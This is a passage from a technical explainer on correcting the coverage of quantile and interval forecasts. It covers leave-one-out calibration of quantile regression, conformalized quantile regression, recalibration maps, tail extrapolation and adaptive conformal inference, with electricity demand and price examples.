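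A dual variable of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the observation would lie above or below a fit made without it. For example, if the middle of three values is removed, any number between the other two is a median, so the removed value may lie on either side of it. The proof excludes such cases by assuming independent observations, continuously distributed outcomes, and either a tiny penalty on the coefficients or a tiny amount of noise in the inputs. Gibbs and colleagues ignored these precautions in their experiments and still got accurate results.

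They also proved that the leave-one-out coverage approaches the true coverage on new data as the numbers of inputs and observations grow together, as long as κ stays below 2/π, or about 0.64. The proof assumes a linear model with independent, normally distributed inputs, but it does not assume a particular shape for the noise distribution. Unlike the earlier theorem, it allows penalties on the coefficients.

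### Where raising the level stops working

The dual variables also give a simple derivation of the under-coverage formula. A fit with many inputs passes exactly through many of its training points, about one for each coefficient, so these points make up a share κ of the data. Suppose that their dual variables are spread evenly between −(1 − q) and q, with an average of q − ½. Let A be the share of points above the fit and B the share below. The dual variables balance when

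q·A − (1 − q)·B + (q − ½)·κ = 0.

Since A + B + κ = 1, this gives B = q − κ/2. Of the points on the fit, a share 1 − q have negative dual variables and would lie below the quantile if left out. Adding them gives a leave-one-out coverage of

q − κ/2 + (1 − q)·κ = q − (q − ½)·κ,

which is the formula in the theorem.

The even spread is reasonable for small κ but must fail at high levels. It implies that A = 1 − q − κ/2, which is zero at q = 0.95 and κ = 0.1 and negative if either is larger. As the level approaches 1, the fitted plane lies on or above all the data, touching about as many points as it has coefficients. Most of those points would lie above the plane if the fit excluded them. Roughly a share κ of new outcomes therefore exceeds the bound, however close to 1 the forecaster sets the level.

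For normal noise, the theorem's equations give a slightly higher ceiling of 90.8% at κ = 0.1. A target of 0.9 cannot be reached once κ exceeds about 0.11. This agrees with the simulations of Gibbs and colleagues, in which adjusting the level was enough for κ up to about 0.1. A target of 0.95, as for the upper end of a 90% interval, is harder and requires at least 19 observations per input.

In one example with 300 observations and 90 inputs, plain quantile regression missed more than twice as often as intended. For a 0.9 quantile in this case, the equations give coverage of about 76%, which leaves 24% of outcomes above the bound instead of the intended 10%. Raising the training level almost to 1 would increase coverage by less than one percentage point.

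To get past the ceiling, Gibbs and colleagues add ridge regularisation, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty stops the model from fitting the noise so closely, so adjusting the level can bring the coverage to the target. Many combinations of penalty and level then have the right leave-one-out coverage. To choose one, they find the best level for each penalty on a grid and discard the penalty if the coverage is still more than 1/n away from the target. Among the remaining penalties, they choose the one with the smallest multiaccuracy error.

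Multiaccuracy error measures how strongly misses are related to the inputs. For each input, one multiplies its value by 1 − τ where the outcome is covered and by −τ where it is not, averages over all observations, and divides the absolute result by the average size of the input. The error is the largest of these figures. If an input marks weekends, its figure is the absolute difference between weekend coverage and the target. For example, if a demand quantile has a target of 90% but covers only 84% of weekend outcomes, its multiaccuracy error is at least 0.06, even if its coverage over the whole week is exactly 90%.

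### Moving the bound instead of the level

Gibbs and colleagues propose two other corrections, which keep the target level τ in the loss. In the first, the forecaster replaces the intercept with a fixed number c, fits the other coefficients at level τ, and searches for the c that gives the right leave-one-out coverage. The other coefficients change with c, so this differs from adding a margin to a finished model.

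Without a penalty, this correction can also raise coverage only so far. In simulations with κ of 0.3 or more, the search almost always ended at the largest c allowed, which was 10 for noise with a standard deviation of 1, and coverage was still too low. Allowing larger values made no difference, because once c is much larger than the outcomes, doubling it just doubles the fitted coefficients, and the same new points fall outside as before. Gibbs and colleagues again add a ridge penalty and choose it in the same way as for the level.

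The second alternative starts from an earlier method by the same three researchers. To forecast a new case, that method adds the case to the training data with a guessed outcome and refits the model. The bound is the largest guess that the refitted quantile still covers. For independent observations, coverage is at least τ under any distribution, but it can be far above τ when there are many inputs.

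A randomised version corrects this. It raises the guess until the dual variable of the new case passes a threshold drawn at random between −(1 − τ) and τ. The coverage is then exactly τ on average over the draws, but the bound for a given case depends heavily on the draw. In a simulation with 200 observations and 40 inputs, the average bound changed by a factor of almost 2.5 with the draw, and the share of outcomes beyond it ranged from under half to over twice the target.

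The new version, fixed dual thresholding, replaces the random threshold with the τ-quantile of the dual variables from the ordinary fit. This removes the randomness, but the number of operations per forecast still grows at least with the cube of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, each forecast takes about a million operations, compared with about 100 for a model with an adjusted level or intercept.

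### Crime rates and news articles

In simulations with 200 observations, all three corrections kept coverage near its target regardless of the number of inputs. Gibbs and colleagues also formed 90% intervals on two real datasets, one on violent crime in American communities and the other on how often readers shared news articles. They trained on 400 communities with up to 99 inputs and on 200 articles with up to 55 inputs, so κ reached 0.25 and 0.28, respectively. They repeated each experiment 20 times with different random splits.

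They also tested the randomised method and conformalized quantile regression, from Romano, Patterson and Candès's *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. The latter sets aside part of the data, here a quarter, to correct the finished bounds.

| Method | Coverage | Width of the intervals | Multiaccuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile regression | too low with many inputs | not comparable | high |
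| Adjusted level, with ridge | correct | among the narrowest | moderate |
| Adjusted intercept, with ridge | correct | among the narrowest | moderate |
| Fixed dual thresholding | correct | wider | among the lowest |
| Randomised dual thresholding | correct | widest, up to twice the adjusted level's | among the lowest |
| Conformalized quantile regression | correct | wider than with an adjusted level or intercept | high |

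Every method except plain quantile regression had the right coverage, so the choice between them depends on the forecaster's other priorities. Adjusting the level or the intercept gave the narrowest intervals. The ridge penalty probably explains much of this, because it improves the coefficients as well as making the right coverage attainable. A comparison with ridge regression corrected on held-out data would have separated these two effects.

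The penalty also explains the higher multiaccuracy error of these two methods. Shrinking the coefficients leaves some of each input's influence out of the forecast, so misses become more frequent at certain values of that input. Their error was still clearly lower than that of plain or conformalized quantile regression, where overfitting did more harm than shrinkage did in these two. Conformalized quantile regression is also hurt by holding back a quarter of the data, which raises κ in the fit from 0.25 to 0.33 on the crime data.

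Both datasets consist of separate cases that the researchers could shuffle and split at random. A harder test would use a time series of demand or prices, with training data from before the test period.

### What carries over to neural forecasters

The dual-variable shortcut requires a convex fitting problem, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Linear quantile regression is convex, with or without a ridge penalty, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Without the shortcut, a leave-one-out check of ES-dRNN would require training about 600,000 networks, one for each hourly outcome in its two years of data.

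One could apply the shortcut to the last layer alone, since that layer is a linear model of the features from the earlier layers. This would be valid for the frozen networks that Bai and colleagues tested, whose hidden layers kept their random starting values. In an ordinary network, the hidden layers have been fitted to every training outcome, so removing an outcome from the last layer's fit does not remove its influence on the features. The resulting coverage would probably be too high.

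Dependence between observations is the other obstacle, and it would affect even a linear model of demand. If the forecaster removes Tuesday at 18:00 but keeps 17:00 and 19:00, the training data still contain most of what was unusual about that evening. Leave-one-out coverage would again look better than coverage on new days.

The usual remedy is to leave out whole blocks of time, such as a month, with a gap on either side long enough for the errors to become nearly unrelated. In rolling validation, the forecaster trains on data up to a certain date, forecasts the following months, then moves the date forward and repeats. This imitates actual use, so the measured exceedance rates include the effect of changes over time. Leaving out single observations or blocks in the middle of the record mostly hides that effect.

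Like the search, both replacements choose the level by its exceedance rate on data the model has not seen. They are practical for a small network. Three validation years, three candidate levels and five networks for each combination require 45 networks, which take less than two days to train on one desktop computer for a model like ES-dRNN. An any-quantile network takes the level as an input, so the forecaster can compare all levels after training once for each validation year.

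Measuring the exceedance rate at two or three levels and interpolating makes better use of the same computing time than a binary search. Near the target, noise in the measured rates can easily send the search into the wrong half of the range.

The level formula can supply the first step if the forecaster treats κ as a number to estimate instead of a ratio to count. Counting ES-dRNN's parameters would give a negative level for a 5% bound. But suppose that validation at level q gives an exceedance rate p below the lower bound. The value of κ that would explain it is

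κ = (p − q)/(½ − q).

When the dRNNCell version of the demand network was trained at 0.05, 6.16% of outcomes fell below its lower bound. This corresponds to κ = 0.026, for which the formula gives a training level of 0.038. Smyl and colleagues had arrived at 0.035 by trial for ES-dRNN, which uses the same kind of cell. For the six bounds of the three ES models, the same calculation gives κ between 0.021 and 0.030, although the training levels differed.

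This rule is only a convenient way to interpolate. The estimated κ reflects every cause of the miss, including changes between years, and it can be negative. With GRU1 cells, only 3.19% of outcomes fell below the bound trained at 0.05, so κ would be −0.04 and the recommended level 0.067. A ratio of inputs to observations cannot be negative, so κ cannot be one here, but raising the level is still the right correction for an interval that is too wide.

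Multiaccuracy error can also be used here, because computing it requires only forecasts, outcomes and a list of inputs. For the 35 countries, the inputs could be indicators for each country and hour, and the forecaster could use the error to choose between networks that all have the right average exceedance rate. However, the largest of many figures is noisy. If one country's yearly rate has a sampling error of 0.65 to 1.2 percentage points and the countries are independent, even a perfect 5% bound would show a largest error of about 1.5 to 3 points. Small differences between networks are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

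The forecaster also can't use any of these calculations to predict how much the next year will differ from the validation years. Such a difference apparently caused the problem with the levels for cES-adRNN. Rolling validation over several years would at least show how far the best level moves from one year to the next, so the forecaster could avoid adjusting it more finely than that.

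## Can the exceedance rates be corrected without retraining the model?

The exceedance rates can be corrected without retraining if the forecaster has some outcomes that were not used in training. The forecaster can shift the predicted bounds by a margin, choose different quantile levels as the bounds if the model outputs many, or keep adjusting the level as new outcomes arrive. These corrections need little computation and also work on a model trained by someone else, such as a large pretrained forecaster. They add almost no information about which days are hard to forecast, so a poor model will still give poor intervals, though with better exceedance rates.

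### Moving the bounds

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from a model that already outputs a lower and an upper quantile. The forecaster applies it to held-out cases and computes a score for each outcome y:

score = max(lower bound − y, y − upper bound).

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer bound, counted as positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. The forecaster sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage. This score is the margin, which the forecaster subtracts from every future lower bound and adds to every future upper bound.

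Suppose there are 19 held-out days. Demand at 18:00 was outside the 90% interval on three of them, the first three in this table, and inside on the other 16, of which the table shows one:

| Interval (GW) | Demand (GW) | Lower bound − demand | Demand − upper bound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46–55 | 57.0 | −11.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 44–52 | 43.2 | 0.8 | −8.8 | 0.8 |
| 47–56 | 56.5 | −9.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
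| 45–54 | 50.0 | −5.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

The position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the margin is the second-highest score, 0.8 GW. An interval of 46 to 55 GW for tomorrow becomes 45.2 to 55.8 GW. If the model's intervals had been too wide, the 18th score would have been negative and the interval would have shrunk.

The guarantee requires the 19 held-out days and tomorrow to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 20 days is equally likely. Tomorrow's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. Demand lies inside the corrected interval when its score is among the lowest 18, which happens with probability 18/20, or 90%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The argument does not depend on the distribution of the outcomes or the quality of the model.

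This 90% is an average over all the sets of held-out days that the forecaster might have had. The true coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points for sets of 19 days and 1.6 points for sets of 365 independent days.

The guarantee also applies only to the total miss rate, so the misses may be mostly on one side. Romano and colleagues give a variant that controls the miss rate on each side. The forecaster sorts lower bound − y and y − upper bound separately and takes a margin from each list. For 5% on each side, the position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so each margin is the highest value in its column: 0.8 GW for the lower bound and 2.0 GW for the upper. Tomorrow's interval becomes 45.2 to 57.0 GW. This variant needs at least 19 held-out outcomes, while a common margin for 90% coverage needs nine.

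Romano and colleagues tested both versions on 11 datasets, such as medical spending and bicycle hire, with 20 random splits of each. Their corrected models used half of the training data for fitting and half for the scores, while the uncorrected ones used all of it for fitting. The target was 90%, and the lengths are relative to the average size of the outcome:

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
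|---|---|---|
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Quantile network, common margin | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Quantile network, separate margins | about the same | 1.58 |
| Quantile random forest, uncorrected | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile random forest, common margin | 90.3% | 1.41 |
| Quantile random forest, separate margins | 91.0% | 1.57 |
| Network point forecast, constant margin | 89.9% | 2.16 |

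The corrected network had both higher coverage and shorter intervals than the uncorrected one, which is possible because the results are averages over datasets. Romano and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the uncorrected intervals were sometimes too wide, and negative scores narrowed them. Using separate margins for the two ends instead of a common one made the network's intervals 13% longer. A common margin probably gives shorter intervals because it leaves more of the misses on the side where covering them would add the most width.

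With CQR, coverage no longer depends on the training levels, so the forecaster can choose the levels that give the shortest corrected intervals. When Romano and colleagues tuned the levels this way, they ended up with levels below the nominal ones. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, Sesia and Candès (2019) compared CQR with a similar method from the same year and found that CQR typically gave tighter intervals.

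### One margin for every situation

For the 35 European countries, the forecaster would have to either divide demand by its weekly average before computing the scores, as in training, or give each country its own margin.

CQR adds the same margin at calm and volatile hours. Suppose that errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 2% of demand in the calm half of hours and 4% in the volatile half, and that 6.5% of outcomes fall below the lower bound at every hour. Lowering the bound by 0.35% of demand at all hours reduces the average rate to 5%, but the rate is 4.6% at calm hours and 5.5% at volatile ones. This flaw is minor for small corrections but grows with their size, and *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that a global adjustment can lead to under-coverage in some operating conditions and over-coverage in others. Training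 at a lower quantile level suits this example better because it moves the bound further where outcomes are more spread out.

### Held-out scores for time series

Electricity demand is not exchangeable, because neighbouring days resemble each other and the pattern changes over the years. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* uses conformal intervals for New York demand, based on percentage errors computed separately for each hour of the day. The researchers fixed their design on data from 2005 to 2013 and applied it once to 111,010 hours from 2014 to August 2026. Coverage ranged from 83.3% to 93.4% between years, so even with conformal correction it was almost seven points below the 90% target in the worst year.

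One response is to keep the scores recent. Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022), in *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, proposed EnCQR, which divides the training period into three consecutive blocks and trains one quantile model on each. The models not trained on a block provide its scores, so the method needs no separate held-out period. During the test, the newest 24 scores replace the oldest 24 each day. The method keeps separate scores for the lower and upper bounds.

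They tested it on 11 hourly series with day-ahead or six-hour forecasts and a 90% target. Their comparison methods were plain quantile regression and EnbPI, an earlier ensemble method that puts a symmetric margin around a point forecast. These are results for LSTM networks, with widths as a fraction of each series' range:

| Series | Plain coverage | Plain width | EnCQR coverage | EnCQR width | EnbPI coverage | EnbPI width |
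|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese electricity customer | 61.0% | 0.15 | 90.0% | 0.26 | 90.0% | 0.33 |
| Norwegian household electricity | 90.0% | 0.28 | 90.9% | 0.24 | 98.0% | 0.37 |
| Solar power | 91.0% | 0.37 | 90.0% | 0.35 | 91.0% | 0.63 |
| Wind power | 89.4% | 0.71 | 91.5% | 0.86 | 90.1% | 0.97 |
| Temperature | 82.0% | 0.20 | 94.2% | 0.27 | 94.0% | 0.34 |
| Average of all 11 | 81.9% | 0.26 | 90.5% | 0.32 | 91.7% | 0.41 |

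The correction made a large difference for the Portuguese customers and the temperature series, but little difference where plain quantile regression already had coverage close to 90%. The solar power results show why it helps to start from quantiles, as EnCQR does. EnbPI gives every hour of a day the same margin, even at night, so its intervals were 78% wider than EnCQR's for similar coverage.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the correction, because EnCQR updated its scores with each day's outcomes while the plain networks stayed fixed. The published formula takes the 0.90 quantile of the scores on each side, which would leave 10% of outcomes beyond each bound, for 80% coverage. Since measured coverage was close to 90%, the experiments probably used the 0.95 quantile.

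Pretrained forecasters need no training data from the series being forecast, which leaves more of it for calibration. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, reserved at most 512 points of each series as input in most cases and used the rest to set a symmetric margin around the point forecast. On four datasets, including hourly electricity demand in Texas, they compared pretrained models with statistical models and gradient boosting, which had to split the same data between training and calibration. The pretrained models gave more reliable intervals when data were scarce, and their calibration was more stable. Because the intervals were built around point forecasts, the experiment does not show how well the models' own quantiles would do after correction.

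Results for electricity prices are also mostly favourable. On Irish day-ahead prices, *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found that plain quantile regression missed 80% coverage with every model tested, and that conformal methods consistently did better. However, conformal intervals can cover more than their target. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) cites conformal intervals around recurrent quantile forecasts of Singapore prices, where coverage ranged from 90.5% to 99.1% by season against a target of 90%.

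### Reading a different level off the model

If a model outputs many quantiles, the forecaster can leave them unchanged and use a different one as the bound. A recalibration map gives the level to use. Suppose 3.5% of held-out outcomes fell below the model's 0.025 quantile and 6.5% fell below its 0.05 quantile. By interpolation, 5% should fall below the 0.0375 quantile, so the forecaster uses that quantile as the lower bound of a 90% interval. The forecaster chooses the level for the upper bound separately, in the same way.

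This has nearly the same effect as training a network at the 0.0375 quantile level, and it moves the bound further when the forecast distribution is wider. An any-quantile network can output that quantile directly, while a model with fixed outputs has to interpolate between them.

For the neural load forecaster in *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids*, 4.3% of outcomes fell below the 0.05 quantile and 93.8% fell below the 0.95 quantile. After recalibration, the share of outcomes below each of its seven quantiles was within 0.4 percentage points of the target. Both bounds were originally slightly too low, so too few outcomes fell below the interval and too many above it, although the researchers describe the fault as mild overconfidence in the tails. Adjusting the quantile level separately for each bound can correct this, but a common margin cannot, because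 it moves the two bounds in opposite directions.

A single map shared by all steps ahead cannot fully correct errors that differ between steps. Suppose the target is 5%, and 2% of outcomes fall below a bound at 18:00 and 8% at 06:00. The average already matches the target, so the map leaves the bound alone, and any other map would raise both rates or lower both. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that the average error measured separately for each step can never fall below half the error that pooling the steps had hidden.

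Their experiments support this. Fitting the maps on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled error by 37% but the error measured separately for each step by only 19%, and the per-step error did not improve for 38% of the combinations of model and dataset. Recalibration raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle from 77% to 91%. Moirai-Small's errors on hourly traffic in the same city cancelled out across hours, and recalibration increased its average per-step error from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

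Recalibration helped most for models whose errors were large on average and varied little between situations. It removed more than half of the pooled error for Chronos-T5, Sundial and TimesFM 2.5, but less than a quarter for every Moirai and Chronos-Bolt model. A forecaster with a long record could fit a separate map for each hour, but each map would have more sampling error.

### When the level lies outside the grid

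A map helps only if the model has a quantile at the level the map gives. Many pretrained forecasters output no quantile below 0.1, and some software returns the 0.1 quantile when a lower one is requested. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *t0* for their model t0-alpha, which outputs five quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9. Across the 97 tasks of GIFT-Eval, a standard forecasting benchmark, 10.9% of outcomes fell below the supposed 0.05 quantile.

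The limit can matter even for an 80% interval. In another test in the t0 report, on hourly electricity prices in Texas, t0-alpha's 80% intervals contained only 74% of outcomes. Widening them to contain 80% requires quantile levels outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. But if a model's intervals are too wide, its 0.1 quantile may already be a good estimate of the 0.05 quantile.

Meyer and colleagues also tried extending the quantiles with exponential tails, in which the bound moves outwards by the same distance each time the probability halves. For example, if the 0.2 quantile is 48.5 GW and the 0.1 quantile is 47.5 GW, the 0.05 quantile is 46.5 GW. For normally distributed outcomes, 4.3% would fall below a bound placed this way, compared with 6.7% for a straight line through the same two quantiles. t0-alpha has no 0.2 quantile, so its tails start from the 0.25 and 0.1 quantiles. The exponential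 tails reduced the share of outcomes below the 0.05 quantile from 10.9% to 5.4%, and the share above the 0.95 quantile from 10.7% to 5.2%, without any training.

On 12 of the tasks, they compared this with three other pretrained models:

| Model | Source of the outer quantiles | Below the 0.05 quantile | Above the 0.95 quantile | Coverage of the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0-alpha, as released | repeats the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles | 9.1% | 11.1% | 79.8% |
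| t0-alpha, extended | exponential tails | 3.8% | 6.3% | 79.8% |
| TiRex | repeats the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles | 9.9% | 10.7% | 79.4% |
| Toto | random samples from a distribution | 4.8% | 7.0% | 78.3% |
| Chronos-2 | learned in training | 7.2% | 5.3% | 74.4% |

Learned outer quantiles were therefore not clearly better than extrapolated ones on these tasks. Ansari and colleagues found Chronos-2 best calibrated in 23 of 24 comparisons, but they compared it only with other models that support extreme quantiles.

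The map may also have to extrapolate beyond the levels it was fitted on. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* took four models with quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99, fitted maps only on the levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and applied them further out. The usual map, isotonic recalibration, is flat beyond the last fitted level. Platt scaling fits a straight line between the log-odds of the stated and realised probabilities, and the line continues into the tails. At the 0.05 quantile, the error averaged 9.8 points without recalibration, 5.8 with the isotonic map and 4.1 with Platt scaling. Fitting the isotonic map on the outer levels as well reduced it to 3.0. At the 0.01 quantile, the isotonic map fitted only on 0.1 to 0.9 raised the error from 7.7 to 10.3 points.

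### Adjusting the level as outcomes arrive

Margins and maps fitted on past data go out of date when volatility changes. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, changes the level after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t)).

Here α is the target share of outcomes outside the interval, α(t) is the share the forecaster aims for at step t, and err(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The forecaster uses the 1 − α(t) quantile of the recent scores as the margin, so a lower α(t) gives a wider interval. With α = 0.10 and a step size γ of 0.02, an outcome outside the interval lowers α(t) by 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and an outcome inside raises it by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Nine outcomes inside offset one outside, so α(t) stays the same on average only if one outcome in ten falls outside.

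The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps. Over T steps, the total change in the level is γ times the sum of α − err(t). The level can't wander far, because below 0 the interval is infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the level rises again, while above 1 the interval is empty and always misses. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Dividing by γT gives

|average of err(t) − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

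This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if they are not exchangeable. Starting from α(1) = 0.10 with γ = 0.02, the bound is 12.6 percentage points after a year of daily updates and 1.3 points after ten years. In practice the rate usually gets close to the target much sooner, but the guarantee alone is too loose to be of much use for a year of daily data.

### The same pinball loss again

ACI can be derived from the loss that trained the quantiles in the first place. Suppose the forecaster tracks the margin m directly and wants it to be the 1 − α quantile of the scores s. The pinball loss at level 1 − α is

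- (1 − α)(s − m) when the score is above the margin, which is a miss,
- α(m − s) when it is at or below the margin, which is a hit.

The slope with respect to m is −(1 − α) after a miss and α after a hit, or α − err in both cases. Gradient descent moves m against the slope by a step size η, which gives

m(t+1) = m(t) + η · (err(t) − α).

The margin increases after a miss and decreases slightly after a hit. To get the update for α(t) instead, let b(t) be the largest value of α(t) at which the interval would still have contained the outcome. A miss occurs when α(t) is above b(t), so the pinball loss at level α, with α(t) as the forecast and b(t) as the outcome, has slope err(t) − α. A gradient step of size γ on this loss is the ACI rule. The slope of the expected loss in the first section was F(u) − q, and ACI replaces the unknown probability F(u) with a single observed hit or miss.

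The connection alone does not prove that coverage is right. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that Gibbs and Candès proved coverage by a separate argument, rather than deriving it from the standard guarantee for gradient descent, which is that the total loss is close to that of the best fixed threshold.

### How quickly should the level move?

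With a larger step size γ, the level α(t) adapts to changes faster but is noisier. Suppose that errors are normal, their standard deviation rises by 20%, and the old scores stay in use. The share of outcomes outside a 90% interval then jumps from 10% to 17%, and α(t) has to fall from 0.10 to about 0.05 to restore the target. With one update a day, roughly two thirds of this adjustment takes 37 days at γ = 0.02 and about five months at γ = 0.005.

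However, α(t) keeps moving even when the original intervals were right. At γ = 0.02, it varies around 0.10 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the true coverage on a given day is often 87% or 93% instead of 90%. At γ = 0.005, the standard deviation is half as large.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 for adaptive conformal inference (ACI). They forecast the daily volatility of 12 shares with a standard statistical model refitted on the latest 1,250 trading days, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. ACI's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if misses were independent and random, while the coverage of intervals with a fixed level drifted far from 90% for some shares, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Their main figure shows four shares for which the fixed level clearly failed, but ACI also did well on the other eight.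 Its coverage varied much more when they used the plain error as the score instead of dividing it by the predicted volatility. Good quantiles or a good volatility forecast therefore remain useful, because the level then needs less adjustment.

ACI also needs each outcome before it makes the next update, and Gibbs and Candès list delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem. A forecaster who issues 24 hourly intervals at midnight can keep a separate α(t) for each hour of the day if the previous day's outcomes are available by then, but each α(t) gets only one update a day.

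### The right rate with useless intervals

ACI can reach the target exceedance rate with intervals that are useless because they span every possible value on most days. Suppose that prices jump so far that every finite interval from the old scores misses. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.02, six misses in a row take α(t) from 0.100 to −0.008, and the interval becomes infinite. The level α(t) then rises by 0.002 a day until it reaches zero, when the interval becomes finite again and the next outcome falls outside it. From then on, nine infinite intervals follow each miss, so exactly 10% of outcomes fall outside their intervals.

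In practice, new scores would enter the calculation and end this cycle, but the guarantee alone does not rule it out, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) stresses. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) likewise calls ACI's guarantee weaker than the usual conformal one, because it concerns only the average over the data stream. The forecaster should also report the average width or the interval score, and count how often the interval was infinite.

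Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) showed in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that holding the miss rate too close to its target can do harm even when outcomes are independent and come from a fixed distribution. Over T forecasts, the miss rate of a perfect interval has a sampling error proportional to 1/√T. An algorithm that must keep the rate closer to the target than that must sometimes issue intervals of the wrong size to offset random variation in the misses. ACI with a constant step size does this, since its bound on the deviation from the target shrinks like 1/T. They proved that a limit of order 1/√T or looser need not slow convergence to correct coverage, while any stricter limit does. Their method converges at the best possible rate by using ordinary conformal intervals and overriding them only when the running total of misses is about to break the limit.

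### Successors to adaptive conformal inference

Most later methods try to avoid a fixed step size. AgACI and DtACI run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and combine them. Gibbs and Candès published DtACI in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Another option is to shrink the step size over time, which lets the level settle when the data are stable but slows its response to a later change.

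Conformal PID control tracks a quantile, corrects for accumulated coverage errors and forecasts the next score, according to *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026). The score forecast could suit electricity demand, where errors have daily and yearly patterns. *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) treats PID control and AgACI as its strongest baselines. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, a version without the score forecast raised the coverage of 80% intervals for European day-ahead electricity prices from about 74% to 80%.

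SPCI instead predicts the quantile of the next error from recent errors, so it can use patterns that a single adjusted level misses. Researchers have tested few of these methods on pretrained forecasters. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) names three recent methods that nobody had yet evaluated on such models, including a version of ACI that also corrects a central bias.

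### Compared with retraining at a new level

| Correction | Computation | Data | Response to changing volatility | Separate control of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining at a new level | several training runs | validation years, which the final model can also train on | none until the next retraining | yes |
| CQR | one pass over held-out data | outcomes kept out of training | only if new scores replace old ones | with separate scores |
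| Recalibration map | one pass over held-out data | outcomes kept out of training, and quantiles near the required level | only after refitting the map | yes |
| ACI | one small update per outcome | each outcome before the next update | continuous, over weeks or months | with one level for each bound |

For a small network such as ES-dRNN, computing time hardly matters, and the use of data matters more. A forecaster who tunes the training levels can afterwards retrain on every year, including the validation years, although the retrained network may need slightly different levels from the one that was checked. CQR and recalibration maps correct one fitted model, so the outcomes used to compute the correction cannot also train that model. With only two years of demand data, holding out one of them would halve the training data, although training on blocks, as in EnCQR, makes this reduction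 smaller.

The quantile levels of cES-adRNN suited 2016–2017, but in 2018 5.9% of outcomes fell below the interval and 3.6% above it. A margin or a map fitted on 2016–2017 would probably have been off in 2018 too, because it would have relied on the same data. ACI with a separate level for each bound could have adjusted during 2018. With γ = 0.02, it would have made about two thirds of the correction in 50 days.

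However, adjusting the levels separately for each country and hour would introduce more error than it removes. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.02, each level would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, which is more than the original error of 0.9 or 1.4 points. The forecaster could instead adjust one pair of levels for all countries and hours, replacing err(t) with each day's share of misses across the 35 countries and 24 hours. That share is much less noisy than a single hit or miss, though weather common to several countries limits the gain. This adjustment would correct the average rate within a few months but leave the differences between countries unchanged.
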